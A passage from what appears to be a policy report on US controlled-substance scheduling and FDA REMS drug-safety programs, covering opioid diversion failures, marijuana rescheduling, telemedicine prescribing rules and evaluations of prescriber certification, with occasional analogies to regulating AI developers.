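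Registration established who the handlers were and whether they held a license, but it did not test their judgment or honesty. Separate programs, such as the opioid REMS and the former waiver for prescribing the addiction drug buprenorphine, dealt with training. A dishonest doctor with a valid license could still dispense large quantities of controlled drugs. By 2010, 98 of the 100 American physicians who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices were in Florida, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), many in clinics that sold pills for cash.

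Quotas failed for a different reason. The DEA estimated medical need partly from past sales and prescriptions, so careless prescribing looked like need and supported a larger quota. The Justice Department's inspector general found in a 2019 review that the national quota for oxycodone rose more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013. In 2020, OxyContin's manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to federal charges and admitted that it had sought higher quotas using data that included prescriptions from doctors it had good reason to suspect of diversion. In 2018, Congress had directed the DEA to estimate diversion and reduce opioid quotas accordingly.

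The suspicious-order system depended on companies to report their own customers. In Colorado, the distributor McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department. McKesson settled with the department for $150 million in 2017, having already paid $13 million in 2008 over similar failures. The DEA also handled the reports it received poorly. The inspector general found that its central database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because the rest sent theirs to field offices. In 2016, Congress made enforcement harder by narrowing the DEA's power to suspend a registration immediately.

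Much diversion happened where none of these controls applied. In federal surveys from the early 2010s, more than half of people who misused painkillers had most recently got them free from a friend or relative. In about four out of five of those cases, the friend or relative had got the pills from a single doctor. Monitoring databases catch patients who go from doctor to doctor, which these friends and relatives had not done.

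The closed system was of some use even in the crisis. Its records later helped states and cities win billions of dollars in settlements, and nobody knows how many pills would have been diverted without it. But most of the failures came after registration, when distributors and manufacturers had the information but little incentive to act on it, because they earned money on each shipment. AI developers could fail in the same way, since they also profit from the customers they are supposed to report or expel.

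### When tighter supply moves users elsewhere

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and therefore to snort or inject. The drug's schedule and prescription rules stayed the same, but the change gave researchers an unusually clean test of what happens when a widely misused drug suddenly becomes harder to misuse.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most where more people had misused the old pill, as would be expected if the new pill drove people to heroin. States with high misuse of other painkillers showed no comparable pattern. Heroin deaths roughly tripled nationally in the years after 2010, and the researchers attributed up to 80 percent of that increase to the new pill.

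Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The increase was steeper in places where people had previously had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. They estimated that each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so total opioid deaths did not fall.

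Other researchers give the change less weight. Compton, Jones and Baldwin argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that heroin use was already rising before 2010, and that cheap, plentiful heroin mattered more than prescription policy. Only a small minority of people who misuse painkillers ever start on heroin. This is consistent with the two economic studies, because a small share of several million people could account for many deaths. Those studies agree on timing and geography, which makes substantial substitution likely, even if 80 percent is too high. They provide less evidence about people who had not yet started misusing opioids, whom the harder pill may have protected.

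Florida had a better result, at least at first. From 2010 the state and the DEA raided cash clinics, stopped most doctors from dispensing opioids from their offices and started a monitoring database. By 2012 the oxycodone death rate had fallen by 52 percent and the overall drug overdose death rate by about 17 percent, according to the CDC. Heroin deaths rose, but by much less than prescription drug deaths fell. These figures stop before illicit fentanyl became common, and they come from one state without a comparison group. Still, they suggest substitution does not always cancel the benefit. How much it does depends on how many people already want the drug badly and how easily they can find a replacement. The same would be true of AI users who could turn to an open-weight model.

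### The cost of Schedule I to researchers

A doctor registered to prescribe Schedule II drugs can generally do research with them too. Schedule I research requires a separate registration. The applicant submits a study protocol, and HHS reviews it along with the applicant's qualifications. The laboratory must also meet the DEA's security requirements and often a state agency's. A study that gives the drug to people also needs FDA permission, as with any experimental drug.

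Supply can also be an obstacle. From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi, under a federal contract, grew the only marijuana that American researchers could legally use. Scientists complained that it was weaker than what people bought and came in few varieties, so they could learn little from it about the products in dispensaries.

Joseph Cochin, a pharmacologist at Boston University, told the Senate in 1970 that Schedule I drugs would be "almost impossible to obtain for legitimate experimental use", as Mason Marks records. He was too pessimistic, since hundreds of researchers now hold Schedule I registrations. But strict control does make it harder to gather the evidence a drug needs to leave Schedule I. For decades the DEA would recognize an accepted medical use only if a drug met five conditions, including adequate safety studies and well-controlled trials proving that it worked.

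A company with enough money can break this loop. The FDA approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy drug that contains a compound from the marijuana plant, in June 2018, and the DEA placed it in Schedule V three months later. This is harder for an old substance or a plant, because a company that can't patent it has little reason to pay for trials. The 2025 law that permanently scheduled the fentanyl family also simplified registration for many Schedule I researchers, including those with federal funding, which suggests that Congress thought some of the earlier burden was unnecessary.

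### Marijuana between two schedules

Marijuana has been in Schedule I since 1970, although most states now allow some medical use. In October 2022 President Biden ordered a review. The FDA evaluated the drug, and in August 2023 HHS recommended Schedule III. HHS replaced the five conditions with an easier test, under which licensed practitioners must have widespread experience with the drug and credible science must support at least one use. More than 30,000 practitioners were recommending marijuana under state programs, so evidence from practice could partly make up for the missing trials. The Justice Department's legal office agreed in 2024 that the DEA's old test was too narrow.

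The department proposed the move in May 2024 and received more than 43,000 comments, a record. Nearly 70 percent asked the government to remove marijuana from the schedules altogether, according to Drug Policy Alliance (2026), which campaigns against drug prohibition. The presiding judge canceled the hearing planned for January 2025 amid complaints that the DEA had biased the proceedings. President Trump ordered officials to complete the move in December 2025.

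The April 2026 order on medical marijuana products took effect without waiting for a new hearing. At the same time, the DEA withdrew its 2024 proposal and restarted the process for marijuana not covered by the order, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). Opponents are challenging the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026).

The hearing on the remaining marijuana began on June 29. On September 29 the judge, Derek Julius, suspended it while he considered whether to admit the GAO's report on scheduling. The DEA had admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants, according to Hasse's *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026). In October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed further briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request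 To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) that the parties had filed those briefs by November 6 and that the judge's recommendation was still pending. The DEA makes the final decision.

Schedule III has a large financial advantage for marijuana companies, because federal tax law denies ordinary business deductions to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs. But it also brings medical sellers into the DEA's registration system. A deadline for those that had applied passed on November 29. The system was built around standard doses and a few large manufacturers, so it fits dispensaries poorly. Jackson (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, that the rules make sense for pharmaceuticals but not for a plant. Angell (2026) reports in *Cannabis companies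 sue DEA over rescheduling requirements* that some companies have sued the DEA over the requirements.

### Prescribing controlled drugs by video

Ryan Haight was 18 when he died of a Vicodin overdose. He had bought the drug from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after him that generally requires doctors to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. The law allowed exceptions for telemedicine, including one for doctors with a special registration that the DEA was supposed to create.

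The DEA suspended the examination requirement during the COVID-19 pandemic and has repeatedly extended the suspension. It published the final rule on special registration on December 2, 2026, eighteen years after the law. The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two kinds of registration. One lets qualified practitioners prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V to patients they have never met in person. The other, an advanced registration for specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors, also covers Schedule II. Practitioners with either kind generally need a further DEA registration for each state where they treat patients.

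The DEA had wanted doctors to check monitoring databases nationwide, but after reading 6,475 comments it accepted that this was impracticable. Doctors must instead check the databases of their own state, the patient's state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient could fill the prescription. The DEA also dropped, for now, a plan to register telemedicine platforms. This leaves out the companies that recruit patients and can profit from prescribing in volume, which seems a strange omission after the experience with opioid distributors.

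The DEA's telehealth prescribing rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the pandemic exception runs until August 15. Pharmacies have until 2028 to start reporting data on these prescriptions, and doctors have until 2032, so the DEA will expand access well before it has all the data meant to detect misuse. Telehealth lobbyists worry instead that parts of the rule could make drugs harder to get, according to Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*.

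### Who should set the schedules

Mason Marks thinks that Congress soundly divided the work of scheduling between HHS and the DEA, and that the agencies abandoned that division. He says HHS too often adopts the DEA's scientific findings or defers to its proposals, while the DEA makes medical judgments without the necessary expertise. He cites MDMA, which the DEA put in Schedule I over the objections of researchers and clinicians.

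The legal dispute is over how to read one sentence of the Act, which makes recommendations from the health department (HHS) on scientific and medical matters "binding" and bars the Attorney General from controlling a drug if HHS advises against it. The Justice Department's lawyers say the recommendations bind the DEA only until it publishes a proposed rule, after which it owes them deference but can depart from them. Marks argues that they bind throughout, which would let HHS veto a particular schedule as well as the decision to control a drug at all. In the 1970 debates, several congressmen described the recommendations as binding without mentioning a time limit, which supports his reading.

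His main reform therefore needs no new law. He wants HHS to use both vetoes, and the DEA to concentrate on enforcement and other matters that don't require scientific judgment.

Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, doubt that better use of expertise would be enough. They identify three difficulties with regulating mind-altering drugs. Bans tend to backfire because people keep buying the drugs. Legal sellers have strong incentives to exploit addicted customers and influence regulators, as Purdue did. Many of the questions are political, because scientists can estimate a drug's risks but can't determine how much pleasure or personal freedom justifies them.

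They propose taking scheduling away from the DEA and giving more people a say in it, including public health researchers and people who use or prescribe the drugs. They would also add two schedules for nonmedical use, one for harm reduction and one for managed sale to the public, and restrict lobbying and advertising by manufacturers. Lawrence was an adviser at the DEA from 2022 to 2023. The proposal addresses a real gap, because the present schedules offer no legal way to sell a drug for nonmedical use. But it would need an act of Congress, and more political control could make schedules change with elections.

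The present split between the DEA and HHS has some advantages. The DEA learns about trafficking and new street drugs from its investigations, while HHS knows about pharmacology and treatment. Because the two agencies have different instincts, they can also check each other's mistakes. The DEA kept pressing for tighter control of hydrocodone after HHS had said no, and HHS eventually agreed.

According to Hasse, the GAO found that the DEA's decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. This agreement could mean that the police do not overrule the scientists, as defenders of the system can argue, or that HHS gives way before it makes its recommendation, as Marks complains. The count also omits proposals that never reached a decision. In 2018, for instance, HHS withdrew its recommendation to put the active compounds of kratom, a plant with opioid-like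 effects, in Schedule I, and the DEA did not schedule them.

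## How a REMS is imposed, run and ended

The FDA and the manufacturer design a REMS around one drug, or a few similar ones, and a particular injury they want to prevent, whereas a schedule puts the same basic controls on every drug in it. Some REMS programs consist of little more than letters to doctors, while others require a pharmacist to get a new authorization for every month's supply.

### Restricted drugs before 2007

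The FDA restricted the distribution of some drugs long before Congress created the REMS. In 1992 it issued regulations, known as Subpart H, to speed up the approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses. One provision let the FDA approve effective drugs that were too dangerous for ordinary sale. As a condition of approval, the agency could limit a drug's use to certain facilities or specially trained doctors, or require doctors to carry out a specified procedure first, such as a test.

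The FDA used this provision in July 1998 to approve thalidomide. Companies in Europe and elsewhere had sold the drug from 1957 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The United States largely avoided this harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval. But doctors later found that thalidomide worked against a painful complication of leprosy.

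Thalidomide's American manufacturer, Celgene, had to run the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.). Celgene registered the doctors, pharmacies and patients, required contraception and pregnancy tests, and limited each prescription to 28 days. It borrowed some of these ideas from earlier programs for isotretinoin and clozapine. The current REMS for thalidomide and its chemical relatives follow the same design.

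Subpart H did not cover drugs for milder conditions, and it gave the FDA little power over a drug already on sale except to withdraw it. So the agency also negotiated safety plans, most of them voluntary, with manufacturers. From 2005 it called these risk minimization action plans, or RiskMAPs, and natalizumab's TOUCH program was part of one. Ambrisentan, which treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, went on sale in 2007 with a RiskMAP that called for monthly liver tests for all patients and monthly pregnancy tests for women of childbearing age, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The FDA could not fine a company that neglected such a plan.

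Congress changed this with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, passed partly in response to Vioxx, a painkiller that stayed on the market for years as evidence grew that it caused heart attacks. The Act added section 505-1, on REMS, to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. When the section took effect in March 2008, sixteen drugs with existing restrictions, including thalidomide, isotretinoin, clozapine and mifepristone, automatically counted as having a REMS. Ambrisentan's plan became a REMS in 2009.

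### The legal test

The FDA may require a REMS if it decides that one is "necessary to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks", in the words of the U.S. Code. It must consider six factors:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug is expected to help
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the known or potential harms are, and how often the same harms occur anyway among likely users
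- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, meaning that its active ingredient is new to the market

Congress did not assign weights to the six factors, so two officials could consider all of them and reach different conclusions. Congress did require the deciding official to be at least as senior as those who can approve a drug.

ETASU, the binding restrictions, must meet a stricter test. The drug must be effective, and the FDA must conclude that without the restrictions it would have to refuse approval or withdraw the drug. Each restriction must also address a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label. If the FDA first approved the drug without ETASU, it must also find that milder measures, such as a leaflet for patients, would not be enough.

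The FDA can impose a REMS on a drug that is already on sale, but only if it has new safety information. Congress defined such information broadly to include trial results, injury reports and published research, and even a new analysis of old data can count. The manufacturer then normally has 120 days to propose a program.

The company therefore writes the first draft and the FDA decides whether to accept it. This makes some sense, since the company knows its supply chain, but it also lets the company shape rules that its competitors may later have to follow. A manufacturer that disagrees with the FDA can take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and health practitioners. The board can review the contents of a program, but not the FDA's decision that the drug needs one.

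### What a REMS can contain

Every REMS for a brand-name drug must include a timetable for assessing whether it works. The FDA can add any of the following:

- A medication guide, which is a leaflet that patients receive with the drug.
- A communication plan, under which the manufacturer writes to health professionals or informs them through their professional societies.
- Special packaging or a safe means of disposal, an option that Congress added in 2018 for drugs that people may abuse or overdose on.
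- ETASU.
- An implementation system, through which the manufacturer monitors how well pharmacies, hospitals and others carry out some of the ETASU, and tries to improve it.

Under most REMS, a doctor's only role may be to receive information from the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*. Programs with ETASU can require much more. The law allows six kinds of ETASU, and a program can combine several.

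| Kind of ETASU | Example, past or present |
|---|---|
| Training, experience or certification for prescribers | Lenalidomide, for blood cancers: doctors must obtain certification |
| Certification for those who dispense the drug | CAR-T cell therapies, for blood cancers: until 2025, hospitals needed certification and a drug on site to treat severe immune reactions |
| Dispensing only in certain settings | Alvimopan, which speeds recovery of the bowel after surgery: hospitals only |
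| Evidence of safe conditions before dispensing | Thalidomide: a negative pregnancy test for patients who could become pregnant |
| Monitoring of each patient | Bosentan, for high blood pressure in the lungs: monthly liver tests |
| Enrollment of each patient in a registry | Esketamine, a nasal spray for depression: clinics enroll their outpatients |

Certification under a REMS applies to the doctor or pharmacy, while a required test result can stop an individual sale. The FDA can use a registry to see how often patients come to harm, but a registry can stop a sale only if the pharmacist has to check it before dispensing.

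### One lenalidomide prescription

Lenalidomide is a chemical relative of thalidomide that doctors use mainly to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Suppose a 40-year-old woman with myeloma needs it.

Before a woman can take lenalidomide, her doctor must get certified by the drug's REMS. The doctor explains the risk of birth defects to her, and both sign a form that enrolls her and records whether she could become pregnant. If she could, she must abstain from sex or use two methods of contraception, starting four weeks before treatment, and she needs two negative pregnancy tests before the first prescription. After that she takes a test every week for the first month and then every four weeks, or every two weeks if her periods are irregular. Men who take the drug don't need tests, but they must use condoms because the drug can get into semen.

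Each month the doctor completes a survey to get an authorization number for the prescription, according to NCODA (2026), an association for cancer care and pharmacy teams. The patient has to complete a survey too. Her authorization expires seven days after her pregnancy test, so the doctor can't rely on an old result.

The prescription goes to a certified specialty pharmacy, where the pharmacist counsels the patient and checks the authorization with the program before sending the drug. The pharmacy may dispense no more than 28 days' supply, may not give refills, and may fill the prescription only if she has seven days' supply or less left.

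The sale stops if the doctor or pharmacy lacks certification, if the patient has not enrolled or has missed a survey, or if she has no recent negative pregnancy test. A pharmacist filling an ordinary prescription has no comparable way to check whether the doctor took the right precautions. The program is still better at checking tests than behavior, since it relies on the patient's own report that she uses contraception. If she becomes pregnant, she must stop taking the drug at once, and her doctor must report the pregnancy.

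The manufacturers must keep records of failures. In a letter on what their assessments must cover, the FDA asks for the number of prescriptions written by uncertified doctors, the number filled by uncertified pharmacies and the number dispensed to patients who weren't enrolled. The manufacturers must also count the times a certified pharmacy dispensed the drug after bypassing authorization. For each failure, they report the cause, the patient's risk category and what they did about it. These counts help identify careless pharmacies, but they don't show how many pregnancies the program prevented.

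### Limits on the burden

Congress tried to stop the FDA from imposing more restrictions than a drug needs. Besides protecting patients' access and the health care system, it required ETASU to be "commensurate with the specific serious risk" listed on the drug's label. Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publish an explanation of how the restriction will reduce that risk. Doctors in remote areas must be able to get certified at a reasonable cost, for example through an online course or by mail.

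The three REMS for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide show how slowly the FDA and manufacturers can align similar programs. In October 2025 Bristol-Myers Squibb, which now owns Celgene, asked the FDA to let it match the lenalidomide program to the other two. The changes included merging a brochure on emergency contraception into other guides and giving pharmacies the same training across all three programs. The FDA approved them on April 27, 2026, 179 days after receiving the request and one day before its legal deadline.

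The FDA must use an advisory committee to ask patients, doctors and pharmacists how to standardize ETASU and make them less burdensome. The law originally required the committee to evaluate ETASU at least once a year, but since 2016 it has required this only "periodically".

These limits are hard to enforce. Congress did not define an undue burden, and the law requires the FDA to judge the burden in light of the drug's risk, so the agency can defend a great deal of paperwork if the possible injury is grave enough. The risk of birth defects, though grave, does not explain why women who could not become pregnant had to keep answering a survey every six months. The FDA did not move to drop that requirement until November 2026.

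### Assessments and penalties

The manufacturer must assess its REMS within 18 months of approval, by the end of the third year, and in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments. It can also end the assessments after three years if it decides the manufacturer has identified the serious risks and is managing them adequately.

The company must report how well the REMS is meeting each of its goals and whether any goal or restriction should change. It must normally submit another assessment when it seeks approval to sell the drug for a new use. This makes sense because a new use can bring in different patients. A program to prevent birth defects that was designed for older people with cancer might not suit young women taking the same drug for a skin condition.

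The FDA must publish the letters in which it acts on proposed programs and changes. If a dispute reaches the Drug Safety Oversight Board, the board's recommendation and the meeting transcript also become public. Section 505-1 does not require the manufacturers' assessments to be published. Outside researchers often have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which makes it harder to check a company's account of its own program.

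If a company violates a REMS, the U.S. Code allows a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If the violation continues after written notice, the penalty is $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total, which a company would reach after about a year. Adjusted for inflation, the maximums are now $377,701 per violation, about $1.5 million per proceeding and about $15.1 million for continuing violations, according to *Penalty adjustment and table* in the online Code of Federal Regulations.

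These penalties are small for a successful drug. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold about $12.8 billion of Revlimid, its brand of lenalidomide, in 2021, so the largest possible penalty is less than half a day's sales. A halt to shipments is a greater threat. A company can't lawfully ship a drug while it is violating the drug's REMS, but the FDA would hesitate to use this power because stopping shipments would also harm patients.

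The penalties apply only to the manufacturer. If a pharmacy skips the authorization step, the manufacturer is expected to correct the problem and can remove the pharmacy's certification. In its April 2026 letter, the FDA recommended that Bristol-Myers Squibb submit within 60 days its plans for audits and for dealing with noncompliance. The company polices the businesses that sell its product, as opioid distributors were supposed to do. It has a somewhat better incentive than the distributors did, because it could lose the drug after a series of birth defects.

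### Changing and ending a REMS

A manufacturer can propose a change to its REMS at any time if it gives reasons. The FDA can also order the company to propose one, either to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks or to reduce the burden on health care. Changes that count as modifications need FDA approval, but the company can make minor revisions after notifying the agency. If the FDA misses its deadline for a decision, the existing program stays in force.

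Flexibility is a large part of the appeal of REMS. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes a description of REMS as "more tiered, nuanced controls" than a choice between selling a drug and banning it. The book counted 74 drugs with an active REMS in September 2018. By then the FDA had ended the REMS for other drugs, including the anemia drugs Aranesp and Epogen in April 2017, according to the American Society of Hematology.

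The FDA can remove a program in pieces, as it did with ambrisentan. At first, patients taking ambrisentan or bosentan, an older drug of the same type, needed monthly liver tests. In 2011 the FDA dropped this requirement for ambrisentan as more safety data emerged, according to *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* (2024). The restrictions meant to prevent birth defects remained for another fourteen years.

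Endothelin receptor antagonists, such as ambrisentan and bosentan, mainly treat high blood pressure in the lungs. In April 2025 the FDA ended the REMS for ambrisentan, macitentan and aprocitentan. That fall it dropped the pregnancy-related requirements for bosentan and the kidney drug sparsentan but kept those for liver damage. The FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* explains that the agency had based the pregnancy rules on animal studies. After two decades of use, reports from patients who took the drugs while pregnant showed no pattern of malformations like the one seen in animals. The FDA concluded that a warning on the label was enough.

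The decision seems reasonable, but the human evidence is limited. The REMS were meant to prevent the very pregnancies that the FDA needed to study, and its announcement doesn't give the number that occurred anyway. A small number of pregnancies could be enough to rule out a risk as large as thalidomide's, but not a smaller one. The labels still state that pregnant patients must not take these drugs and still advise contraception, but patients and pharmacies no longer have to prove that they followed the rules.

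CAR-T cell therapies treat blood cancers with a patient's own immune cells, which a laboratory alters to attack the cancer and doctors then return to the body. The cells can cause a dangerous immune reaction called cytokine release syndrome, or damage the nervous system. The REMS programs therefore required hospitals to be certified and to have immediate access to tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction. In June 2023 a professional society brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others to consider whether existing safety standards were sufficient, according to ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025). The FDA loosened the programs a year later, as OncLive (2024) reported, and ended them in June 2025.

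The FDA (2025) said it ended this REMS because cancer doctors had learned to recognize and treat the reactions, they had established guidelines for doing so, and reports of the two side effects had remained stable. The agency also wanted to reduce the burden on hospitals and help rural patients. It did not decide that the danger was smaller than it had feared. The label keeps its most prominent type of warning, and manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers.

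Stable reports under a REMS can't show what will happen without one, particularly at hospitals that are new to the treatment. The argument from experience is stronger for specialist centers that have treated many patients. It may also be a reason to make some restrictions temporary from the start, since their purpose is to protect patients while a profession learns to use something new.

The CLL Society, a group for people with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, welcomed the removal of the REMS in *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), but expected little immediate effect because the treatment remained expensive and complicated and few hospitals offered it.

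The FDA has kept the REMS for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide but is easing their requirements. In November 2026 it told the drugs' makers to propose changes, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). Doctors will be able to let some patients take pregnancy tests at home. Patients will no longer have to complete a survey before starting treatment, and women who can't become pregnant will no longer have to complete one every six months. The FDA had already allowed the same flexibility for iberdomide, a related drug it approved in August.

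Patients who could become pregnant will still need pregnancy tests as often as they do now, and a confirmed negative result before each prescription. The FDA set no deadline for the changes, and the current rules apply until it approves them.

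## Prescriber certification and training: what evaluations found

Certifying doctors is useful only if it changes what they prescribe, and evaluators of REMS programs have seldom measured that directly. They have mostly used quizzes about a drug's risks and records of whether doctors, pharmacies and patients completed the program's steps, such as enrolling and signing forms. Neither shows that prescribing became safer or that fewer patients were harmed, because a doctor can pass the quiz, sign every form and still write a dangerous prescription. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) analyzed the FDA's assessment plans with a framework that also separates a program's effectiveness from its implementation.

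### The Inspector General's 2013 review

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), examined manufacturers' latest assessments of 49 REMS programs. Ten assessments arrived late, and 23 left out information that the FDA had requested. The FDA had no power to penalize companies for these omissions.

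FDA reviewers had concluded that only 7 of the 49 programs were meeting all their goals. They judged that 21 were not, couldn't tell for 17, and recorded no conclusion for the other four. Of the 19 programs with ETASU, the binding restrictions, one was meeting all its goals. Programs with ETASU have since become the norm, making up 59 of the 63 REMS in force in May 2023, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

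The review is stronger evidence that the FDA couldn't tell whether its programs worked than that they failed. Reviewers usually marked a program down because patients or prescribers knew too little about the drug's risks. The evidence for that came largely from surveys, and the FDA itself had found that some of them had too few respondents, unrepresentative samples or no objective standard for whether someone knew a risk. The figures therefore don't show that 42 programs failed to protect patients.

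In 11 programs with an earlier assessment for comparison, 19 of the 22 deficiencies that FDA reviewers had identified were still present at the next assessment. The FDA had formally evaluated the ETASU of only one drug, isotretinoin, although the law then required an evaluation every year.

The FDA accepted six of the inspector general's seven recommendations. The seventh was to ask Congress for power to enforce its assessment plans, and the FDA said only that this deserved consideration if an opportunity arose. It also warned that the effects of REMS would always be hard to measure. By April 2020 it had carried out four of the seven recommendations.

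### Fast-acting fentanyl

Some fentanyl products act within minutes because patients absorb them through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden flares of cancer pain in patients who already tolerate opioids. The label defines tolerance as taking at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. A dose can stop the breathing of anyone without that tolerance.

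Milder safety plans had already failed. According to FDA (2018), by 2008 doctors were prescribing one of these products, Fentora, to growing numbers of patients who weren't opioid-tolerant, and people taking it for migraine and back pain had died. An advisory panel voted 17 to 3 against approving Fentora for non-cancer pain and recommended registering doctors and patients.

The REMS that followed began in March 2012. Every doctor who prescribed the products to outpatients had to complete training and enroll, and renew both every two years. Pharmacies also needed certification, and doctor and patient had to sign an agreement about the risks.

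*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents on the program, obtained through a freedom of information request. In the five-year assessment, 92 percent of the prescribers surveyed knew that the products were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance. But the manufacturers' analysis of insurance claims found that 35 to 55 percent of patients, depending on the product, were not tolerant. In the previous year's analysis, the overall share was 51 percent (12,916 of 25,322 patients).

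Analysts counted patients as opioid-tolerant if they had filled a prescription for another opioid that provided a sufficient dose for at least seven days in a row immediately before the fentanyl prescription. This method can miss opioids that patients paid for in cash or received in a hospital, so the true share of patients without tolerance may be lower. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) cites 42 percent, from the same assessment that produced the 51 percent figure. Even a third would be alarming, since a main purpose of the program was to keep the drug from patients without tolerance.

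The quiz results probably overstate what prescribers knew. Only about 6 percent of those contacted over the five years answered before each survey closed at roughly 300 responses, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. In the four-year survey, 34 percent of prescribers said they gave the products to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer, a use that is legal but went against the training. Their reasons included that the products worked well, that they acted fast and that other drugs had failed. So ignorance wasn't the only problem, and more training is unlikely to change the mind of a doctor who knows the label and disagrees with it.

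At first, doctors had to declare on the agreement form, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this and a related requirement restricted clinical judgment, the FDA let doctors declare instead that they understood the definition of opioid tolerance, without having to state that the patient met it.

The FDA then took years to act on the evidence of misuse, as its correspondence with the manufacturers and its later announcements show.

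| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | The FDA asks manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients who are not opioid-tolerant |
| August 2015 | The FDA asks for an analysis of insurance claims |
| December 2015 | Manufacturers report that 51 percent of patients are not tolerant |
| November 2016 | The FDA asks for a more detailed analysis |
| December 2016 | Manufacturers report 35 to 55 percent, depending on the product |
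| December 2017 | The FDA concludes that the program is not meeting its overall goal |
| March 2019 | The FDA announces stricter rules |
| March 2021 | The stricter rules take effect |

The manufacturers could suspend or remove prescribers who broke the rules. In five years they reported no case of a doctor prescribing to a non-tolerant patient and removed no one for inappropriate prescribing, although their own claims analysis suggested that thousands of non-tolerant patients had been prescribed the drugs. They had looked for violations mainly in program records and reports to a call center. Like the opioid distributors, they had little reason to look harder. In May 2019 a federal jury found executives of Insys, one of the companies in the program, guilty of bribing practitioners to prescribe its fentanyl spray, Subsys.

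### Whether certification changed fentanyl prescribing

Rollman and colleagues could not show whether prescribing had been worse before the program. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) compared prescribing trends among Medicare patients before and after the program began in March 2012, using prescriptions for all opioids as a control. One co-author worked at the FDA.

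Before the program, about 30 percent of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share dropped by about a fifth when the program began and kept falling through 2014. Total fentanyl prescriptions dropped by 27 percent, while opioid prescriptions overall showed no such drop. About a year later, fentanyl prescriptions began to rise again, and they returned to near their old level as sales of Subsys grew. The number of prescribers stayed lower, so each wrote more prescriptions on average.

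The program did not clearly improve doctors' choice of patients in other respects. Prescriptions fell by 27 percent both for patients with cancer and for those without. Some doctors apparently found certification too much trouble and stopped prescribing the products to anyone, including the cancer patients for whom the FDA had approved them.

The two studies are compatible. Fleischman and colleagues used a more generous test of opioid tolerance than the manufacturers did, counting patients as tolerant if their average opioid dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The share of patients who are not tolerant can also fall substantially and still be too high. Certification seems to have made prescribing somewhat safer in this one respect, but by much less than the FDA intended.

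When the FDA announced the stricter rules, Commissioner Gottlieb acknowledged in *Statement from FDA Commissioner to Strengthen Requirements* that there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescribing behavior". According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing. A registry recorded every outpatient.

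Checking each prescription is more promising than relying on training, but few patients were left to test it on. The number of patients filling prescriptions for these fentanyl medicines at retail pharmacies had already fallen from about 14,400 in 2012 to 4,700 in 2017. By September 2024, when the manufacturers stopped production, fewer than 150 patients remained, according to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. The FDA says it did not ask the manufacturers to stop.

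### Voluntary training for opioid prescribers

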